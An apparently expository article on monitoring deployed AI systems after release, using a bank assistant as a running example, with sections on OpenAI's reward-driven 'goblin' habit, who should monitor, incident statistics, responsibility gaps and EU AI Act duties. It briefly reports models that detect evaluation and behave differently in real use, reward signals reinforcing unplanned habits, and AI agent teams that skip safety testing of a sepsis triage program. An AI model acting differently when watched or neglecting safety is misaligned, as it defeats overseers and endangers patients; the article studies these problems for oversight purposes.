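# Monitoring rule-governed systems after deployment, and deciding whether unplanned behaviour stays

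## Rule-governed systems and behaviour nobody wrote into them

A rule-governed system is one that should follow stated rules, which may be code, training objectives, instructions, operating policy or law. Examples include an AI model with a written behaviour specification, a fleet of driverless cars, a stock market and an online game. These systems also do things that their rules don't describe. Chatbots pick up verbal habits, and players find profitable tricks that a game's designers overlooked. Builders often learn of such behaviour only after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines deployment as starting when a system goes into at least partial operation, so a trial with a few hundred customers counts.

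An imaginary bank puts a customer-service assistant in its app, using a language model that another company trained. The company that trained the model is the provider, the organisation that builds and supplies a system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The customer who types a question is the user. An affected person is anyone the assistant's answers have consequences for, including people who never open the app, such as the other holder of a joint account. A public authority, here a banking supervisor or an AI regulator, is outside both companies and can make demands of them.

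One organisation can hold two of these roles. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, includes the "downstream provider" in its table of legal terms, meaning one that builds an AI system around its own or someone else's model. A bank that builds its own assistant may therefore be both a provider and a deployer. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the parties whose instructions a model should give weight to (Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users) from third parties whose interests should count. The affected person, here the joint account holder, is in the weakest position because they have interests at stake in the conversation but cannot instruct the assistant.

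### The layers of rules

Rules at five levels affect the bank's assistant, and different people write them. Legislatures write the law, which for a European bank includes the European Union's AI Act. The law also changes. Amendments now in force delay the Act's high-risk obligations for many systems, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick.

The provider writes the behaviour specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's own specification, the Model Spec, as partly a description and partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the models do. Outsiders can use it to judge whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It covers only the model, leaving out memory, custom instructions and monitoring, which also shape what a customer experiences.

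Askell and Carlsmith want this layer to rely less on rules. They keep a few hard constraints but otherwise prefer to cultivate judgement, arguing that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". They acknowledge that this makes the model's behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. A model trained this way will often act well in ways that no rule describes, so a reviewer has to compare its behaviour with stated values as well as rules.

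The training objective shapes the model more directly than any document does. During training, a score called the reward signal makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored highly. Engineers choose this signal to represent the conduct they want, but training also reinforces any other behaviour that raises the score.

Operating instructions are the text that a deployer attaches to every conversation. The bank might tell its assistant to discuss only the bank's products and to pass complaints to staff. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* rank instructions, from highest to lowest authority, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. A bank building on an OpenAI model would write at the Developer level, so its instructions would override a customer's wishes but not OpenAI's fixed limits.

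Code is the last layer, and it can make an action impossible where a written rule only forbids it. If the bank's software gives the assistant no function for moving money, users cannot get it to move money however they word the request. *Rule Making and Rule Breaking*, Whitson's study of how game companies govern players, adopts a distinction between a game's written rules, the formal structure in its code, and the unwritten rules of etiquette. It also reports the argument that technical constraints act more immediately than written rules and prevent bad conduct instead of responding to it afterwards. Users of any shared system develop their own conventions, so unwritten etiquette matters outside games too.

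The layers do not always match. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. An automated grader scored each answer from 1 to 7, and scores of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn that the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% failure rate does not estimate how often it departs from the specification in daily use. The failures still show that a clause in the specification is weak evidence of what the model will do.

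### Emergent behaviour, malfunction and misuse

For practical purposes, emergent behaviour is a regular pattern in what a system does that no rule describes. It arises from the rules, from training, or from the way the system's parts and users interact. Researchers often use a stricter definition. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) reserves the term for behaviour of a whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and that nobody could deduce or explain from the components singly. That definition suits the study of many interacting agents, but it is too narrow for deciding what to do about a behaviour, because a pattern can be unplanned even when its cause is fully traceable.

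OpenAI's models provide a small example of behaviour that no rule called for. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%, after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language but did not mention creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations in which no one had chosen the personality.

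A malfunction occurs when the system fails to do what a rule or setting requires. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings and mistakenly shortened it at a third, which it restored on 4 February. Nobody had to debate whether the third setting was better that way, because the correct value was known. Misuse results from what a person does with the system. *Article 3* of the AI Act describes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A fraudster who uses the bank's assistant to learn how genuine bank messages sound is misusing it, even if the assistant works exactly as designed.

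Whether unplanned behaviour counts as a malfunction can change, because the rules can change. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, but it may fix the conflict by changing either the behaviour or the specification. The conflict alone therefore does not show which of them was wrong.

Suppose that a few weeks after launch, the bank's assistant starts ending its answers about overdraft fees by telling customers that they may ask for a refund. This is true because staff can grant refunds at their discretion. The bank has not instructed the assistant to do this or forbidden it. The tip is neither a malfunction nor misuse, and the bank must decide whether it approves.

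### Intended or not, good or bad

"Unintended" means only that the builder did not plan the behaviour. Both intended and unintended behaviour can be good or bad, which gives four combinations, shown here with further examples from the bank.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The assistant explains how to block a lost card. | On instruction, the assistant makes it tiresome to close an account. |
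| Unintended | The assistant spots signs of a scam in a customer's question and warns the customer. | The assistant gives fuller answers to customers who write fluently. |

Darius and colleagues treat whether behaviour was planned and whether it is good as one question. They group intended, expected and required behaviour as "positive" and its opposites as "negative", which is a convenient shorthand in a study of risks. The shorthand does not account for unplanned behaviour that is useful or planned behaviour that does harm. The latter is common enough, and Askell and Carlsmith point to media and applications built to hold attention that fail people's long-term interests. A monitoring team that adopted the shorthand would remove useful behaviour because it was unplanned and keep harmful behaviour because someone had approved it.

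The hashtag is a well-known example of unintended behaviour that a company came to welcome. In 2007 Twitter had no good way to follow a topic among people who did not follow one another. Chris Messina, a web marketing specialist and keen user, thought the # sign could help, though he called the idea "rather messy" in *Groups for Twitter; or A Proposal for Twitter Tag Channels*. When he took it to the company's office, staff were trying to repair an outage, and one of them sent him off with a sarcastic "Sure, we'll get right on that," according to Twitter's *The hashtag at 10 years young* (2017). In another account, relayed in The Conversation's *Twitter and the way of the hashtag*, an extract from a book by Jean Burgess and Nancy Baym, one founder told him that hashtags were "for nerds" and another that no one would ever understand them. Messina started using the sign anyway, on 23 August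 2007.

Many users were no keener, and Messina conceded in *Twitter hashtags for emergency coordination and disaster relief* that people were either lukewarm about hashtags or hated them. He was writing during the San Diego fires of autumn 2007, when people used #sandiegofire to track the news and he was lobbying media organisations and prominent users to adopt the sign. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Decade Ago, the Hashtag Reshaped the Internet* identifies the fires as the hashtag's first widespread use. By December, an outside website was indexing hashtags. Twitter did not act until the summer of 2009, when it turned them into links that opened a search. Writers Write's *Twitter Turns Hashtags Into Links* (2009) approved of the change and noted that spammers were already exploiting hashtags.

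For almost two years, the hashtag was a convention among users that nothing in Twitter's code supported. Twitter's builders had not intended it, but it was not spontaneous, since Messina campaigned for it. People came to see it as a good thing only later, and never without reservations. Burgess and Baym credit hashtags with a large part in protest movements (tweets with #Blacklivesmatter went from 48 in June 2014 to 52,288 that August) but call some other uses "downright toxic". Anyone who judged the hashtag good in 2007 or 2009 could have considered only the uses that people had found by then.

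### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Rao and colleagues write that tests before release are valuable but cannot find all such behaviour. These tests mostly take place in controlled settings. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

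Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in testing. If a behaviour appears in one answer out of every thousand, a test of 596 prompts, the size of OpenAI's set, has about a 55% chance (0.999^596) of missing it, even if the prompts are drawn at random from real use. An assistant that gives a million answers a month would show the behaviour about a thousand times a month. In discussing its own training, OpenAI likewise refers to edge cases "that only show up at scale". It adds that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations unlike those it trained on.

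NIST's report gives three reasons for monitoring after deployment:

1. to confirm that the system works reliably and as expected in real conditions;
2. to track unforeseen outputs, which may come from the model's own variability or from changing inputs;
3. to identify unexpected consequences of putting the system into new or changing contexts.

Real users cause much of the trouble under the first two headings. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of its answers. The company withdrew it less than a week later, after automated monitoring picked up a rise in content flags. Consequences of the third kind can appear even when the model doesn't change. The bank might connect its assistant to a new fraud-detection tool, or customers might start sending their own AI agents to argue about fees, and tests of the original assistant would have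 covered neither.

### Seeing, judging and changing

Dealing with an unplanned behaviour requires the ability to see it, judge it and change it. A small firm that builds and runs its own software may be able to do all three, but in the bank's case these abilities are divided among different parties. The bank can read the conversations, subject to privacy law, while the provider may have no access to them. Rao and colleagues quote an earlier study by Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors the use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. Only the provider can retrain the model, so the bank is limited to changing its own instructions and code. A customer sees a single conversation and cannot tell whether the refund tip is a recurring behaviour or a one-off.

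The power to judge is the one organisations most easily forget to assign. One participant in NIST's workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and Rao and colleagues list who should monitor at all as an open question. Noticing the refund tip does not give the bank's analysts a decision right, which is the recognised authority to settle whether a behaviour is kept, limited or removed. The customer-relations department may like the tip, the finance department may dislike it, and the provider may regard it as a matter for the bank.

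Meanwhile the assistant keeps giving the tip. Behaviour continues until someone changes the training, instructions or code that produce it, so failing to decide whether to keep it has the same effect as deciding to keep it.

The habit OpenAI's models developed of mentioning goblins shows how that happens, and also that a neglected behaviour can grow. A safety researcher had noticed the creatures by November 2025 and asked colleagues to check for them. They measured the increase, which "did not look especially alarming", and the habit stayed. With GPT-5.4 it grew enough to prompt a second analysis, which found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Part of the growth came from OpenAI reusing the models' own answers, goblins included, as training examples, which made later answers more likely to contain them. In March 2026 OpenAI retired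 the personality. It also removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

Unplanned behaviour sometimes disappears by luck, without anyone deciding to remove it, for instance when a provider replaces the underlying model. The goblins, however, persisted after GPT-5.1 was retired. Delay also makes later removal more disruptive, because people come to rely on what a system does whether or not anyone planned it. If the bank leaves the refund tip in place for a year, its customers will come to expect it and will mistake its removal for a new policy on fees.

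## Choosing who monitors

Before the bank can decide what to do about the refund tip, someone has to notice it, and practitioners do not agree on whose job that is. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI, the largest with 157 people, and reviewed 87 papers. The questions Rao and colleagues list as unsettled include who should monitor, who should remedy an incident and how to spare customers the burden of checking. One attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Because the organisers had asked for gaps, barriers and concerns, the answers are good evidence of what practitioners find unclear, but not of how often monitoring goes undone.

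### Five possible monitors

Four questions help compare candidates: what they can see, what they can change, who pays for the work, and whether they gain by not looking. The table gives the answers for the bank's assistant.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can change | Who pays | Does it gain by not looking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Patterns across many deployers, where contracts let it read their conversations; the training data | The model and its specification | The provider, which can pass the cost on in its prices | Often, since it has to repair the faults it finds |
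| Deployer (the bank) | Its own conversations, complaints and refund figures | Its instructions and code; it can also switch the assistant off | The bank | When the behaviour saves or earns it money |
| Public authority | What firms and the press report, and what it demands to see | Nothing directly, but it can order firms to act | Taxpayers, or firms through a levy | Rarely, though it may lack the staff to look |
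| Independent third party | What its client shows it | Nothing | Usually the client | If a harsh report would cost it the next contract |
| Users, or agents inside the system | Their own dealings with the assistant | Their own use of it | They do, in time and trouble | When the behaviour benefits them |

The provider's advantages are scale and access to the cause. An odd phrase that looks like an accident in one bank's conversations points to the training if it appears at forty companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers already screen conversations. Fast classifiers check inputs and outputs in real time, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for failures that the real-time checks miss. However, these classifiers look for harmful content or policy breaches, and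 the refund tip is neither. Rao and colleagues also cite work by Pratt and Tanjaya on the legal reasons why a provider may not see the bank's conversations. Logs can contain personal data that nobody may share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can block sharing altogether.

The bank's staff understand what an answer means for its business. They know that the refund tip is true and roughly what it costs, and they can rewrite the assistant's instructions the same afternoon. But the bank will look harder for behaviour that loses it money than for behaviour that benefits it. The finance department has good reason to look for a costly tip, but an assistant that makes it tiresome to close an account keeps customers, and no department's budget improves when someone discovers it. The cost of monitoring also deters companies. One view from the workshops was that either monitoring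 must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must accept paying more for it.

A public authority can demand records that firms would never volunteer and compare one bank with another. The law already gives authorities, providers and deployers some of these tasks. But the authority sees little of daily operation, so a banking supervisor would probably hear of the refund tip late, if at all. According to Sidhu and colleagues, public bodies and incident databases that track failures across the industry rely mainly on media reports and public disclosures, and their tracking supplements monitoring by providers and deployers but doesn't replace it. Staffing is also a problem. Rao and colleagues quote an earlier finding that many US federal agencies "lack critical capacity regarding algorithmic oversight".

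One workshop attendee asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. The best answer is to use an independent third party, but independence helps little without access. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Attendees also complained that outside evaluations are often one-off events. A one-off evaluation cannot detect behaviour that begins after it ends.

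Users are present in every conversation and feel the harm first. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some harms with diffuse effects, so detection relies entirely on reports from the people affected. They also cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, which found that humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of them. But people don't report problems when reporting is troublesome or when they don't know they can, and pop-up surveys mostly draw answers from unhappy users. Customers who benefit from a behaviour, for example by getting €30 back, have no reason to complain about it.

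Some behaviour shows up only when someone looks at all the participants together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 2026) gave populations of 50 GPT agents a routing tip, then added one sentence warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Someone reading a single agent's log would see a cautious choice and no fault. The bank would face the same difficulty if its customers' own AI agents all reacted alike to the assistant's output.

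A monitor with a partial view can sometimes work out what it missed. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes robots that serve six offices and must not enter an occupied one. Only some of the corridors have cameras. One robot starts in office E and another in office A. The cameras miss the first robot's next move, but then catch it leaving A. It must have entered A through an unwatched corridor, and the second robot was in A when that move began, so the first robot broke the rule. In the paper's tests, reconstructing unseen actions in this way significantly increased the number of violations the monitor detected. The bank could use its refund figures similarly. A jump in requests from customers who use the app suggests that the assistant has been telling them something that prompts those requests.

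No single party can see every sign of trouble, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so the bank needs several of these monitors. It still has to decide which of them is accountable for the monitoring as a whole.

### Who finds failures in practice

Records of past failures give some idea of who tends to notice them. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 of the 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They left out entries from before 2020, along with scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of the 480, or 5%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings.

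Software then searched the reports on each incident for signs that the organisation had met several duties. One was post-market monitoring, the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems keep collecting and reviewing evidence about them once they are in use. The search found full or partial compliance in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents and in 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can make only one improvement should start with internal monitoring.

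The contrast is partly a result of how the study coded incidents. The coding rule for this duty combined monitoring keywords with the detection method, so an incident that a company caught itself was more likely to count as monitored. The study reports a significant result (p < 0.001) from a test of whether detection and compliance are independent, but the coding rule had already linked the two. Under NIST's voluntary risk framework, where the coding also included recalls, corrections and disclosures, the gap is much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

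The underlying counts are similar even though the percentages are far apart. 87.5% of 24 is 21 incidents, and 5.3% of 456 is about 24. So outsiders still raised the alarm in slightly more than half of the incidents with documented monitoring.

Another limit of the sample, which Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the database holds only failures that became public. If a bank catches a bad habit in its assistant and corrects it the next day, the failure never appears there. The sample therefore can't show that companies detect only one failure in twenty. Many of the incidents may also predate the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, so a missing record of monitoring doesn't necessarily mean that a company breached a duty. The study does support the narrower conclusion that outsiders raise most of the failures that become public, so whoever monitors the bank's assistant needs a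 way to hear from them.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Suppose the assistant had promised refunds that the bank does not give, and customers had lost money by relying on the promise. The provider trained a general model and never mentioned refunds. The bank's engineers connected it, its compliance team approved the instructions, and a manager agreed to the launch after reading the test results. All of them did something ordinary. Thompson (1980), a political theorist writing about government officials, calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

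People usually blame either whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argues that both distort the idea of responsibility. The person at the top may have had no part in the failure, and blame shared by everyone gives no individual a reason to act differently. He prefers to judge individuals by roughly whether their conduct contributed to the outcome (the causal test) and whether they acted knowingly and freely (the volitional test). The engineer may plead under the first test that someone else would have connected the model anyway, and the manager may plead under the second that nobody told her about its output.

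The manager's excuse that she didn't know is much weaker if finding out was her job. This is a good reason to name a monitor before anything goes wrong. Naming one also helps with more than assigning blame. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argues that the problem of many hands also makes failures harder to investigate and correct.

Responsibility seems harder to assign when a system learns. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the people who make or operate a learning machine can no longer predict its behaviour, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. He thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

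Some philosophers reply that Matthias treated several kinds of responsibility as one. Deserving blame for a harm is different from having a duty to explain it to the public, and both differ from having a duty to prevent the next one. A machine's unpredictability may weaken the case for blame but leave the duties to explain and prevent intact. Another reply is that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, so whoever sets it to work gives it permission to act and takes on responsibility at that moment.

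For monitoring, the replies are more convincing than the original claim. The bank could easily have predicted that a language model would do something unplanned, even if it could not have predicted the refund tip, and that is a reason to appoint someone to look. Nobody at OpenAI could have been expected to foresee the goblins either, but the company could no longer plead ignorance once staff had measured the increase in November 2025. Matthias's argument still has some force for very rare behaviour. If the assistant gives a harmful answer once in ten million conversations, a conscientious monitor may well miss it, and it would be hard to say that anyone had failed in their duty.

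### What happens to responsibility in teams of AI agents

Responsibility can also become diffuse among AI agents that work as a team. Researchers can study this by running the same project dozens of times under different arrangements. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

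No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 and discharging the other 73 patients would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The finished program therefore showed which goal its builders had put first.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer that has tested one agent therefore knows little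 about how a team of them will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that agents in a team were leaving safety to one another. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. All three behaviours were less common in Mythos Preview teams than when the agent worked alone. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams for safety on the sepsis task. The gap shrank to 4 points after the analysis adjusted for the three behaviours, so they statistically account for 84% of it. This is an association, because the study did not assign the behaviours at random. The association was much weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

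Three remedies did not reliably close the gap: telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety, making them refer concerns to the manager, and having them review one another's work. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the team's safety score by 26 points, the written requirements alone by 15, and the two together by 32. The lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models. Greater safety also worked against the task's other goal, because a safer program generally had to treat more patients.

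A lead does not fix every coordination failure. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on a shared resource, and compared them with a single coordinating agent that serves everyone. Its 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. In the budget scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

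Adding a lead with no jobs of its own helped the budget teams at every size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, the led teams outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen. Letting only a lead check out made little difference for Opus 5 in group orders, each of which included a special request from one user. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders in which the team had failed to honour this request, and 47.4% of the Opus 5 reruns honoured it when only a lead could check out, compared with 45.5% when nothing was changed.

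The problem with the orders was that agents often placed them before seeing the request. The request had been sent to the ordering agent in at least 94% of cases, but the agent could see it when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

The bank's monitors will be people, so these experiments apply to them only by analogy, but research since the 1960s has found a similar diffusion of responsibility among human bystanders. The experiments suggest that one person should have authority over the whole assistant and receive reports in time to act on them.

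### Paying participants to watch one another

Participants in a system are well placed to watch each other, but checking takes effort and each would rather leave it to the others. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to pay them for it. Its example is a website where software agents post content under a norm, a rule that agents can break, which forbids posts such as abusive comments. An agent pays one token to post. Other agents can volunteer to check the post before it appears. The system picks one of them, and that agent earns tokens only if it finds a violation.

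A monitor who finds a violation earns 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that break the norm. If one post in five does, b is 0.2 and the reward is five tokens. The monitor has to check five posts, on average, to find a violation, so each check earns an average of one token. Posting costs one token, so agents check other agents' posts to earn the tokens they need to post.

The scheme keeps the total number of tokens constant, because agents with plenty stop volunteering to monitor and agents with none cannot post. When an agent posts, its token goes to another agent chosen at random. When a monitor finds a violation, its reward comes from a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens. The scheme also works without fines, which an agent could escape by leaving and returning under another name.

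Alechina and colleagues prove that if agents break the norm only by accident, a large enough population of sufficiently patient agents can reach a stable state in which they check every post and catch every violation. Stable here means no agent could gain more than a very small amount by changing its strategy.

Monitors who are rewarded only for finding violations cannot keep catching every deliberate one. If they did, agents would stop breaking the norm, and the monitors would find nothing, earn nothing and stop looking. Agents would then have a reason to break the norm again.

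The solution is to accept a few violations and check posts at random. Suppose a permitted post is worth 1 to the agent that posts it and a forbidden post is worth κ, where κ is more than 1. If the system checks a fraction 1 − 1/κ of posts, a forbidden post gets through with probability 1/κ, so its average value is κ × 1/κ = 1, the same as a permitted post. If κ is 2, checking half of all posts is enough. The designer also picks a tolerable violation rate. For a rate of 1%, the reward would be 100 tokens, and the system would check more often whenever violations were clearly above that rate.

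Two agents might collude, with one planting a violation for the other to find. Alechina and colleagues argue that this does not benefit them as long as the agent who checks the post and the agent who funds the reward are both chosen at random. In their simulations, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the prediction with as few as 1,000 agents.

All of this assumes that any agent can easily recognise and prove a violation. The refund tip breaks no rule, so a monitor working for such rewards would earn nothing by reporting it and would learn to ignore it. Peer payment is better suited to enforcing existing rules than to discovering behaviour the rules never described. A bank could reward customers for reporting surprising answers, but someone at the bank would still have to judge which reports deserved a reward.

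### A worked assignment for the bank

In the bank's case, the deployer is best placed to take the main responsibility for monitoring, because it has the conversations and complaints and can turn the system off. It is less reliable when the behaviour makes it money. The assignment below is meant to correct for that through the monitor's reporting line and pay, and through checks by people she did not choose. The names and time limits are invented.

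| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Ines Duarte, head of service quality. She reports to the chief risk officer, and her bonus does not depend on sales or on what the assistant saves. |
| Deputy | Tomasz Wolny, complaints manager. He has the same logins and powers, and takes over whenever she is away or cannot be reached within an hour. |
| What they watch for | Any regular pattern in the assistant's answers that the bank did not plan, whether or not it seems welcome. |
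| Data access | All conversations, with names and account numbers masked; complaints; daily figures for refunds and account closures; a log of every change to the instructions, code and model version. |
| Authority to pause | Without asking anyone, either of them may route a topic to human staff, or switch the assistant off, for up to five working days. Neither may decide to keep or remove a behaviour for good. |
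| Reports from customers and outsiders | A "report this answer" button in the app, a short form for branch staff, and a public address for researchers, journalists and people who do not use the app. |
| Reports from bank to provider | A named engineer at the provider receives masked examples, a count, the date of the first case, the model version and a list of recent changes at the bank. The engineer acknowledges the report within one working day and gives a first view of the cause within five. |
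| Reports from provider to bank | Ten working days' notice of any planned change to the model, and same-day notice of faults at other deployers that could affect the bank. |
| Budget | Two half-time analysts, paid by the risk department. |
| Checks on the monitor | Internal auditors read a random sample of conversations each quarter and compare it with Duarte's log. An outside firm does the same once a year, and the board's audit committee chooses and pays it. |

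The two entries about the provider have no force unless they are in the contract. The bank has to negotiate them before it signs, because it will have far less bargaining power once the assistant is running. A smaller company could combine several of these jobs and use its outside auditor less often, but it would still need a deputy to monitor the assistant when the main monitor is on holiday.

The refund tip might pass through this arrangement as follows. A branch clerk fills in the form after three customers in one week say the app told them to ask for their money back. Duarte's analysts search the masked conversations, find the tip in a large share of answers about overdraft fees, and trace the first case to the week of a model update. Duarte sends the examples to the provider's engineer. She does not pause anything, because the tip is true and no customer is losing by it. She records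 her findings, the date and the weekly cost in refunds, and passes the record to the person at the bank who holds the decision right. If the assistant had been promising refunds that the bank does not give, she would have sent every question about overdraft fees to human staff that day.

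## What the law assigns, and to whom

The bank set up its monitoring by choice. The EU's AI Act applies most of its monitoring duties only to high-risk systems, and an assistant that answers questions about fees isn't one. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams or judging creditworthiness, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device.

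Suppose a software company sells the bank a second tool, which scores loan applicants. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list. The software company is the tool's provider and the bank is its deployer, and the Act assigns duties to both.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The current wording of Article 72, reproduced in *Post-market Monitoring by Providers*, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use them to check that it still meets the Act's technical requirements. The effort should be in proportion to the risk. Where relevant, the analysis must include the system's interaction with other AI systems. For example, if applicants use AI agents to write their loan applications, the provider should check whether the agents have all learned which phrases raise a score.

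The article is weaker on the source of the data, which "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources. A provider whose customers send it no data therefore has to look elsewhere. The reporting terms the bank negotiated for its assistant would matter just as much for the loan tool.

The provider also has to write a monitoring plan, for which the Commission was originally going to impose a binding template. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. Providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out. Authorities may find it harder to compare plans that don't share a format.

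Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system no longer conforms to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

Article 26 requires the bank to give oversight of the loan tool to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or rights even when staff use it correctly, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and stop using the tool. This duty to stop goes further than the power the bank gave Duarte, who may pause the assistant but doesn't have to.

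A bank that complies with the EU's financial rules on internal governance counts as having met the duty to monitor. How closely anyone examines the loan tool will then depend on how the banking supervisor interprets those rules.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. A deployer that spots one must tell the provider first and then the authority. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Engineers' first instinct is usually to patch the fault, so a company needs to tell them about this rule before an incident happens.

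### Whether anyone owes these duties yet

Published accounts differ on whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for both. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the requirements for Annex III systems. Both dates are in the text of the Act, and readers can see how they fit together in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with every change marked by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

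Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Articles 20 and 26 are in Section 3, so the same dates apply to them. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which no exception postpones, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026.

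Both articles, however, place their duties on providers of high-risk systems. Article 6, in Section 1, determines which systems are high-risk, and it has not taken effect. Until it does, no system is legally high-risk, so neither duty applies. Two other parts of the text support this reading. Article 72 requires the provider to check compliance with Section 2, which doesn't apply yet either, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due three months before the Annex III date.

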